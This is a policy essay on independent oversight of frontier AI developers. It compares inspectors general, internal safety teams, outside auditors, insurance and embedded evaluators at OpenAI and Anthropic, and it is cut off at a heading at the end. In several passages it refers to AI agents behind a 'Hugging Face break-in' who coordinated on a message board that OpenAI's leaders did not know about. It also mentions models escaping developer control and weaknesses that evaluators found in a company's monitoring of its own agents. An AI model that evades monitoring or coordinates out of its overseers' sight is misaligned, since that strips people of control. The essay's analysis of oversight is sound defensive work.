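In March 2025 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department's statutory inspector general to review Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, as DefenseScoop reported. Hegseth declined to be interviewed, according to Just Security. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense's Reported Use* (2025) found that he had broken the department's rules by sending sensitive, non-public information to a Signal group hours before American strikes in Yemen. The report came out in December, more than eight months after the request. That is far too slow for a decision about releasing a model, but an officer who needed Hegseth's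 written permission would probably never have started the review.

While this inquiry was open, Hegseth changed how the military handles complaints to inspectors general. In a memo of 30 September 2025, described by MeriTalk, he told the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to work with the department's inspector general on changes including a seven-day credibility check for each complaint. Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) adds that offices must track people who complain repeatedly. Hegseth said the process had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat".

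A quick filter might spare some officers a long and baseless inquiry. But Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the Air Force, told the Daily Herald that the changes came from complaints by people around Hegseth and not from any study or data. Whoever is right, Hegseth could order the changes by memo, whereas he couldn't repeal the law under which the inspector general was investigating him. (The law has limits too, since President Trump had already dismissed at least 17 statutory inspectors general.)

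A chief executive answers to a board rather than a superior officer. If safety staff report only to the chief executive, they have no one else to take a complaint about the chief executive to. A developer that wants to use the military model would therefore need its own version of the two-day rule that sends such complaints straight to the board.

### The Columbia accident

NASA offers more direct evidence, because its safety staff dealt with dangerous technology under pressure from a launch schedule. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its heat protection at launch. Hal Gehman, who chaired the investigation, also identified an organisational cause, which Warwick reported as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". According to PBS (2003), the investigators concluded that NASA had no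 independent safety programme. The people who checked the shuttle programme were too dependent on the organisation they were checking.

After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a commission warned NASA about a "silent safety" system in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of resources, people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the one the commission described.

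Ball and the investigators draw nearly opposite lessons from the same accident. He thinks NASA treated safety as a separate box to tick, while they wanted safety staff with more independence. The investigators support part of his diagnosis, since they criticised shuttle managers and engineers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". They also thought NASA's culture depended on top managers supporting junior staff who pointed out problems, and no reporting line can guarantee that support. But they had studied NASA far more closely than Ball had, and they still thought independence was missing. Columbia is therefore better evidence for protecting safety staff than for dispersing them among other teams.

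### Safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in the summer of 2023 to research how to align and interpret very powerful models. In May 2024, it announced that the team would no longer exist as a separate unit. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI had fired another member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that April for allegedly leaking information.

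According to Ball, OpenAI's stated reason was that it was integrating the team with its other research teams. Ball thought this was probably a healthy move and noted that Meta and Google DeepMind had done something similar. Leike said he left because he disagreed with senior management about how to build advanced AI safely. He also said the company should devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models. Ball gave this little weight because Leike had just lost an internal power struggle. One of Ball's readers replied that the people who remained had stock options to protect, so they weren't obviously more trustworthy than Leike.

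Another reader made the more basic objection that Superalignment was a research project, comparable to the group at Anthropic that studies the inner workings of models, and was not responsible for policing other teams. Ball called this a fair point but stood by his analysis, because he thought the team's leaders saw the whole company as accountable to them. His evidence was Leike's public statements, which are weak support for a claim about how the team behaved at work.

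The reader was probably right, and if so, the team's closure is weak evidence about whether internal watchdogs cause resentment. It does show how quickly a company can close a safety team it has no obligation to keep. OpenAI's preparedness team, whose reported closure the company disputes, was much closer to a watchdog than that team was.

A later event has also weakened one of Ball's arguments. In 2024 he told a reader that OpenAI had released very capable models without a notable safety incident, and he asked for a single example of a model behaving as people worried about extinction had predicted. The Hugging Face break-in two years later is at least close to such an example, although nobody has shown that a separate Superalignment team would have prevented it.

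The weeks before that break-in are some of the best evidence for putting safety staff near the chief executive. By OpenAI's account, its leaders didn't know about the message board that an internal team had found in May. A trusted adviser who went from team to team, as an Army inspector general does, might have told them in time, while an auditor who visited every three months probably wouldn't have.

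If a chief executive knows about a danger and wants to release the model anyway, a safety adviser who reports to that executive can do little except argue or resign. Protected auditors who report to the board are more useful in that case, if the directors are willing to act. A developer could follow the Defense Department and have both, with testers and incident staff under the chief executive and a separate audit team under the board. How much to spend on each depends on whether the chief executive usually doesn't hear warnings, or hears them and rejects them. OpenAI's promised records of what its Safety Advisory Group received and decided could help answer that, if someone outside management were allowed to read them.

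## The case for outside auditors and evaluators

Supporters of a third view want outsiders to check a company's safety work and report their findings to someone other than the company. They think that a protected auditor and a chief executive's trusted adviser are both too dependent on the company simply because they work for it, whatever the terms of their contracts. An insider may also own shares in the company.

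Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence until he left in October 2024. He says nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he said, according to The Decoder.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) contrasts AI developers with Boeing, which isn't the only one to decide whether its planes are ready to fly, and with drug companies, which don't have the final say on their own trial results. But Boeing also shows that an outside regulator helps only if it does some of the checking itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work.

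### Who the outsiders could be

The simplest form of outside auditing needs no new law. Brundage has founded a nonprofit institute, AVERI, that promotes independent audits of frontier models. He thinks big businesses may demand audits before they buy a model, and that insurers or investors could require them too, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI voluntarily made agreements with four outside assessors in November. But a company can stop volunteering for audits, and may be most tempted to do so when it has something to hide.

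Fathom, another nonprofit, wants governments to license the auditors. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in would get a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Dean Ball, who argued against separate safety teams inside companies, has proposed a similar scheme called "private governance", according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

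Two members of Meta's Oversight Board suggest a standing body with its own members and funding. It would make some binding decisions about a company and publish its reasons.

Governments could also send in their own inspectors. British and American government institutes already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues think governments shouldn't do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They want private auditors to do the work while public authorities set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, much as in financial auditing.

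Those concerns are reasonable, but public inspectors have a big advantage over private ones because they don't need the company's business. The Government Accountability Office, for example, doesn't compete with other auditors for contracts from the departments it examines.

### What a frontier audit covers

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would need secure access to non-public information. The paper has more than 40 authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have some interest in audits becoming more common.

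The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting critical files or escaping its developer's control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm

To test this list, the researchers reviewed the latest 300 cases in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every case except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. The researchers left out society-wide changes, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

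An audit would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They mostly tested models and paid little attention to the organisations behind them. A company-wide audit would also cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

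A conclusion about a model can become misleading within days if the company changes the software around it. Auditors would also state what their conclusions depend on and withdraw them when that changes. They would combine periodic reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous monitoring, a mix that resembles the options Gomez and colleagues set out for internal auditors.

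### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ a lot in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. If a developer says that its agents can't reach the internet during tests, for example, the auditor might read the company's own test results and judge whether they support the claim. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. One early example it gives is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work.

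At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. For example, she might interview on-call staff and read past incident records. At AAL-3, she takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything important.

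The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, for both technical and organisational reasons. So even an AAL-2 audit couldn't rule out that a company had hidden a serious problem. A statutory inspector general can't always rule that out either, but can question people under oath.

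### What the law requires

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Governing, its SB 315 had the support of AI companies and passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The governor signed it in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

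The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. These organisations would examine risks from models a company uses internally as well as those it releases.

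If such a verifier finds that a developer's defences against cyber misuse are too weak, it must send its report to the developer and to an Under Secretary at the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't decide whether the government sees it. This resembles the dual reporting of an inspector general. The developer has fourteen days to say what it will do about the problem, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier decides that the danger is imminent and catastrophic, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

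None of this is law yet. Representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

AI Frontiers reported that California's SB 813 failed this session, but the legislative record in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. In an early version, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed that protection before passing the bill.

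The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organisations. No developer has to use one, and in a lawsuit an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

| | Who is covered | Must they take part? | How often | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Yes, from January 2028 | Yearly | Law |
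| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yes | Yearly | In committee on 9 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yes | At least every six months | In committee on 9 September 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Any developer that opts in | No | Not set | Law |

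Connecticut has also enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help companies in court but not shield them completely.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these schemes let the developer hire its own auditor. AI Frontiers describes this as the key design flaw, although it accepts much of the case for outside checks. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

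Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for its compliance audits. The bill leaves rules on licensed verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Banning such payments blocks the most direct way to buy a favorable result, but an auditor can still worry that an unfavorable one will lose her next year's contract.

The energy company Enron is the usual warning about auditors' conflicts of interest. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions in consulting fees from it. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

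Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

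The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence. The government would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it. The prospect of losing its business could give a verifier a strong incentive to be careful, but the bill weakens the incentive from lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims couldn't sue the verifier unless its wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would rarely have to pay for the damage.

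### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor. The law there required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

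The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for the new system and left the rest under the old one, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the rules.

The researchers changed several things at once. They randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system, so those plants couldn't pick their own. The auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't threaten to withhold payment. Soon after the audits, independent technical staff did "back-checks", visiting a random sample of the plants to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks more closely.

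Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the rules helped even without a change of auditors.

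The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator knew their true emissions.

This is much stronger evidence than a story about one scandal, but because the researchers introduced the changes together, it's hard to say how much each one contributed. A second inspector can also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas two competent experts could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Back-checks would probably work best for the parts of an AI audit that others can repeat, such as a test of whether a model refuses certain requests.

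The FRONTIER Act includes something close to a back-check, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But the bill has no central payment or random assignment. Gujarat's results suggest both would be worth adding.

### A shared fund or compulsory insurance

Koivula and Tlaie propose something closer to the Gujarat system. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. They note that large American companies pay audit fees in the same range. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

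The proposal would stop developers from dropping assessors they dislike. It doesn't include random back-checks, though the fund could easily pay for them. A harder problem is the role of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If developers can also leave the fund when they like, its assessors may still feel some pressure to please them as a group. A law making the payments compulsory would solve most of this.

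AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Developers could still choose their insurers, but an insurer that underestimates a danger, whether by mistake or to please a client, may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect carefully.

The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay, uses house fires to illustrate why insurers might push for more care than their customers would choose. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner gets none of that extra benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit, so it has more reason to press for the work.

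The argument depends on insurers being able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what the customers use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. AI catastrophes could also cost more than any insurer can pay, and an insurer has little reason to care about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

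Insurers would therefore still need someone technically skilled to inspect the developer. If insurers hired the auditors, the auditors would at least be working for someone who loses money when a warning goes missing.

### A standing board like Meta's

An auditor hired for a year may not be around to see whether the company acts on her report, but a permanent board could keep asking. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend such a board to frontier developers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post.

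They say an AI board should have funding that the company can't take back, and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can't be removed without cause. It should apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, and publish its reasoning. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. They consider Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust promising but too opaque by these criteria. Its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it.

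The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on whether to remove or restore a particular post. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. However, that figure counts small fixes the same as changes that were burdensome for Meta.

A 2023 case shows the difference between the board's two powers. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his political opponents in a Facebook video. Meta followed the board's order to remove the video but refused its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

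The board has even less influence over Meta's overall direction. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and said it would end its US fact-checking programme. The board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily, but it couldn't reverse them.

Releasing a new frontier model is much more like those changes than like removing one video. A release can be worth billions of dollars to the developer, which would therefore have a strong reason to keep it outside the board's binding powers. A developer that copied Meta's arrangement exactly might have a board that can overrule it on small matters but only advise it on the release.

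## Access to records, systems and staff

An auditor who can't see a company's incident log has to rely on the company's account of it. This is true whether the auditor is a protected employee, an adviser to the chief executive or an outside evaluator, so all three views depend on the terms of access. US inspectors general have had a legal right of access since 1978, but the Justice Department still withheld some records from its own inspector general for years.

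### What the law gives an inspector general

The Inspector General Act entitles an inspector general to all records, reports, documents and other material an agency has about the programmes he or she oversees. An inspector general who wants a hospital's maintenance contracts doesn't have to show that anyone has done anything wrong.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from people outside the government, such as a contractor with suspicious invoices, and courts can enforce these subpoenas. Most inspectors general can't use a subpoena to make someone testify.

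Inspectors general are also entitled to "direct and prompt access" to the head of the agency. If an official unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports it to the agency head and later includes it in the regular report to Congress. But the 1978 act provided no neutral person to settle the dispute if the agency head agreed with the official.

### The Justice Department dispute

Until 2010, the FBI routinely gave the Justice Department's inspector general sensitive material such as wiretap recordings and grand jury testimony. The Inspector General Act hadn't changed, but the FBI's lawyers then decided that they had to check first whether other laws allowed this. Those laws restrict who may see wiretap evidence, grand jury material and some credit records, and the lawyers doubted that an inspector general always qualified.

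The new practice delayed several reviews, including one of Fast and Furious, an operation in which federal agents let guns reach Mexican drug traffickers. In these cases the Attorney General or the deputy eventually approved the release of the records, on the grounds that the review would help them run the department. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected that he couldn't be independent if he needed permission from the people he was reviewing.

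In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress to complain about refusals of access at the Justice Department and elsewhere. That December, Congress barred the department from spending money to deny its inspector general access, unless the Inspector General Act itself expressly limited that access.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, still sided largely with the FBI. It concluded that the words "all records" were too general to override specific secrecy laws, and that the spending rule wasn't clear enough either. The inspector general could have the protected material for many reviews but not all, so the department's lawyers would have to decide which reviews qualified.

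The inspector general had no practical way to sue his own department, so he had to go back to Congress. The Inspector General Empowerment Act, signed in December 2016, gives inspectors general timely access to all agency records despite any other law, unless that law specifically mentions inspectors general and limits their access. Grand jury material has a separate procedure.

The FBI's concerns had some basis, because wiretaps record the private conversations of innocent people, but the inspector general's office had been handling such material for years. Before the 2016 act, the inspector general had to argue that a secrecy law didn't apply, but now an agency that wants to withhold something has to find an exception that Congress wrote for the purpose.

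### The suit against Dick Cheney

Two House Democrats asked GAO, the American audit office, to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met while drawing up the government's energy policy. Cheney's office refused to hand over most of what GAO requested, and GAO took the dispute to court in 2002.

The law let GAO demand the records in writing, report a refusal to Congress and the President, and then sue. The President or his budget director could have blocked the suit by certifying that releasing the records would seriously harm the government's work, but neither did so. David Walker, the head of GAO, sued in February 2002.

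A federal judge dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December because Walker had no standing, meaning he hadn't suffered the kind of injury required to bring a case. The judge also noted that neither house of Congress nor any committee had authorised the suit or subpoenaed the records. He never decided whether Cheney had to hand them over, and Walker did not appeal.

Congress responded in January 2017 with the GAO Access and Oversight Act, which authorises GAO to sue for agency records and requires courts to treat that authorisation as continuing until Congress repeals it. This addresses the question of authorisation, but a judge could still find that GAO lacked standing because it had suffered no injury, since the injury requirement comes from the Constitution.

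Both watchdogs had a written right to records but no quick way to get a neutral decision when someone refused. Horowitz's office waited about six years for Congress to act, and GAO waited fourteen. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman is better placed because a 1967 law gives the ombudsman the High Court's powers to summon witnesses and demand documents, except for Cabinet papers. The law also lets the ombudsman refer anyone who obstructs an investigation to the court.

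A developer that wants to give a watchdog reliable access should decide in advance who will settle disputes over access, and choose someone who doesn't work for the managers under review. It should also set a deadline for rulings, since one made after a model's release may be of little use.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based inside a developer. They have no statutory right of access, so their access depends on what the company agrees to. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an ideal in which evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should be able to see.

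Earlier visits were much more limited. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI. More days on site would probably have helped as much as more documents.

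In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters reports that the pair could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, in which one person spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring.

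Anthropic went considerably further in October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

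Anthropic gives employee-like access to METR's team, which is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators, but not to everyone it calls an evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations:

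- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs and help to debug them.

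The terms differ a lot:

| | People and time | Systems and records | Internal messages | Speaking to staff | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Not among the access reported | Some technical staff | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Not listed as off limits | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Anthropic, which excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
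| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | No Slack | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told about others | OpenAI, if access is infeasible, insecure or exposes intellectual property |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | METR staff, starting with one training run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No Slack | Unclear | OpenAI, through "agreed access" |
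| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | No Slack | Approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | OpenAI, which decides on each extra request |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Interpretability researchers | "Deep access" to models and systems | No Slack | Unclear | Unclear |

(Slack is the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use at work.)

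Some of this access is valuable because an evaluator with only the public product would not have it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and bring some of their own tools.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is more like the 2016 act, in that the team starts with broad access and the company lists what it withholds. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that staff need internal approval to share details of a model's architecture. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce instead lists what the evaluators may see, and they must ask OpenAI for anything else.

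This matters most when evaluators don't yet know what they are looking for. If a Transluce researcher reads a transcript in which an agent mentions an unfamiliar message board, she may need another team's logs to follow the lead, and OpenAI would have to approve her request. A METR researcher at Anthropic could probably read such logs without requesting approval, if the company's own risk staff can see them.

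According to Reuters, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and important evidence of the model's dangers, so evaluators sometimes most need the most sensitive records. Secure rooms and company devices reduce the risk of a leak while still letting evaluators see the records.

### Altman's pledge

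In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four can read internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

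Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in support her point. An evaluator who studied only models and test results would have had little chance of noticing that OpenAI's leaders hadn't heard about the agents' message board. An evaluator who could also read staff messages or talk to the team that found the board might have learned this.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the break-in, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he may hold a grudge, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

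In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

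The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access, and OpenAI concedes that METR's first assessment is less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. The lack of standards doesn't explain much, because Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier without such standards. thezvi points out that OpenAI linked the November programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise.

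But the programme is still worth having. OpenAI calls it a first phase and plans with Transluce to broaden access after the pilot, in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the arrangement as having "scoped rules of access", a more accurate label than Altman's.

### The companies' own safety and audit staff

A developer's safety staff usually see far more than a visitor does, but their access depends on permission that managers can withdraw without breaking any published rule. No frontier developer appears to have given its own safety or audit staff a published right to see everything relevant to their work. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets employees request summaries but gives them no right to see the underlying logs.

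Internal auditors in other industries often have more access. The model charter from the Institute of Internal Auditors, which a company's board can adopt, gives them full and unrestricted access to the records, property and staff they need for an audit. An AI developer could use almost the same wording and add logs, test results and training systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors already have a right to inspect their company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. If managers refuse, a director can ask the state's Court of Chancery to enforce that right. It's less clear whether "books and records" would include a model's weights or a live training run.

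A board could authorise its auditors in writing to inspect records on the directors' behalf. A manager who refused an auditor access would then be refusing the board, and a director could take the matter to court. This would help only if at least one director was willing to sue.

### Access under strain

Outside evaluators have a weaker claim to access than directors do. A court can enforce a contract, but Transluce's contract lets OpenAI decline requests for more access without breaching it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers under review, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

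A government can seek records through the courts in ways that these evaluators can't. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents for the case. If OpenAI turns down an assessor's request, the assessor can usually only appeal or complain in public.

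Most of these agreements are too new for anyone to know whether companies will honor them when they badly want to refuse. The FBI cooperated with its inspector general for years before it stopped, so a few months of cooperation at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't prove much. It would be better evidence if METR published something that seriously embarrassed Anthropic and METR's staff still had the same access a year later.

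OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face analysis. Contractual access would look much more reliable if, after another serious incident, evaluators could choose the dates, get the logs within days and interview the staff who had been on call.

Transluce's report may provide some evidence sooner, because it will list the team's requests and which ones OpenAI approved or declined. A refusal that the Safety and Security Committee reversed over the executives' objections would be the best sign that the appeal route works. A list with no refusals would be harder to interpret, since evaluators who hope to be invited back may ask only for what they expect to get.

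## Who receives the report when there is no legislature

A watchdog can have full access to records and still write reports that nobody acts on. American inspectors general can't order an agency to do anything, so they rely heavily on reporting to Congress as well as to the agency head. No company has anything like Congress, but a company watchdog could report to several other people and institutions.

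### What Congress can do with a report

If an inspector general finds that an agency has paid for software that doesn't work and the agency head ignores the finding, Congress can still act, because it gets the report too. It approves the agency's budget, so it can withhold money. It can also change the law, as it did in 2016 to settle the Justice Department's dispute over access. A committee can question the agency head at a public hearing and subpoena officials who are unwilling to appear. The agency head can't dismiss members of Congress, and some will be keen to pursue the finding because exposing waste gets them noticed and the party out of power gains when the administration looks bad.

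Dual reporting works less well when the president's party controls Congress, because committee chairs then have less reason to embarrass an agency. A Republican Congress didn't stop President Trump from firing at least 17 inspectors general. Britain partly avoids this problem because, by convention, an opposition member chairs the House of Commons committee that examines the National Audit Office's reports.

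A good substitute for Congress would be able to learn things without the chief executive's help and make the company act on them, and the chief executive couldn't replace it. It should also have some reason to want to find problems. The candidates differ a lot:

| | What it can learn | What it can compel | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board safety committee | What managers and auditors send it, and what its members ask for | Whatever the full board has authorised | The full board |
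| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear, because its governing agreement is private | Changes to part of the board | The trustees choose successors, but a large majority of investors can remove them |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | What the company's directors receive, and more on request | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | The Foundation's board |
| Regulators | What the law requires companies to report, and what a subpoena produces | Penalties, often through a court | Voters or elected politicians |
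| Courts | The evidence in a case | Documents, testimony, payments and changes in conduct | Nobody at the company |
| Shareholders | Company reports and, with a court's help, some internal records | Usually a change of directors, but not at OpenAI | Nobody, though they can sell |
| The public | Whatever the company publishes or insiders reveal | Nothing directly | Nobody |

### Boards and the 2023 dispute at OpenAI

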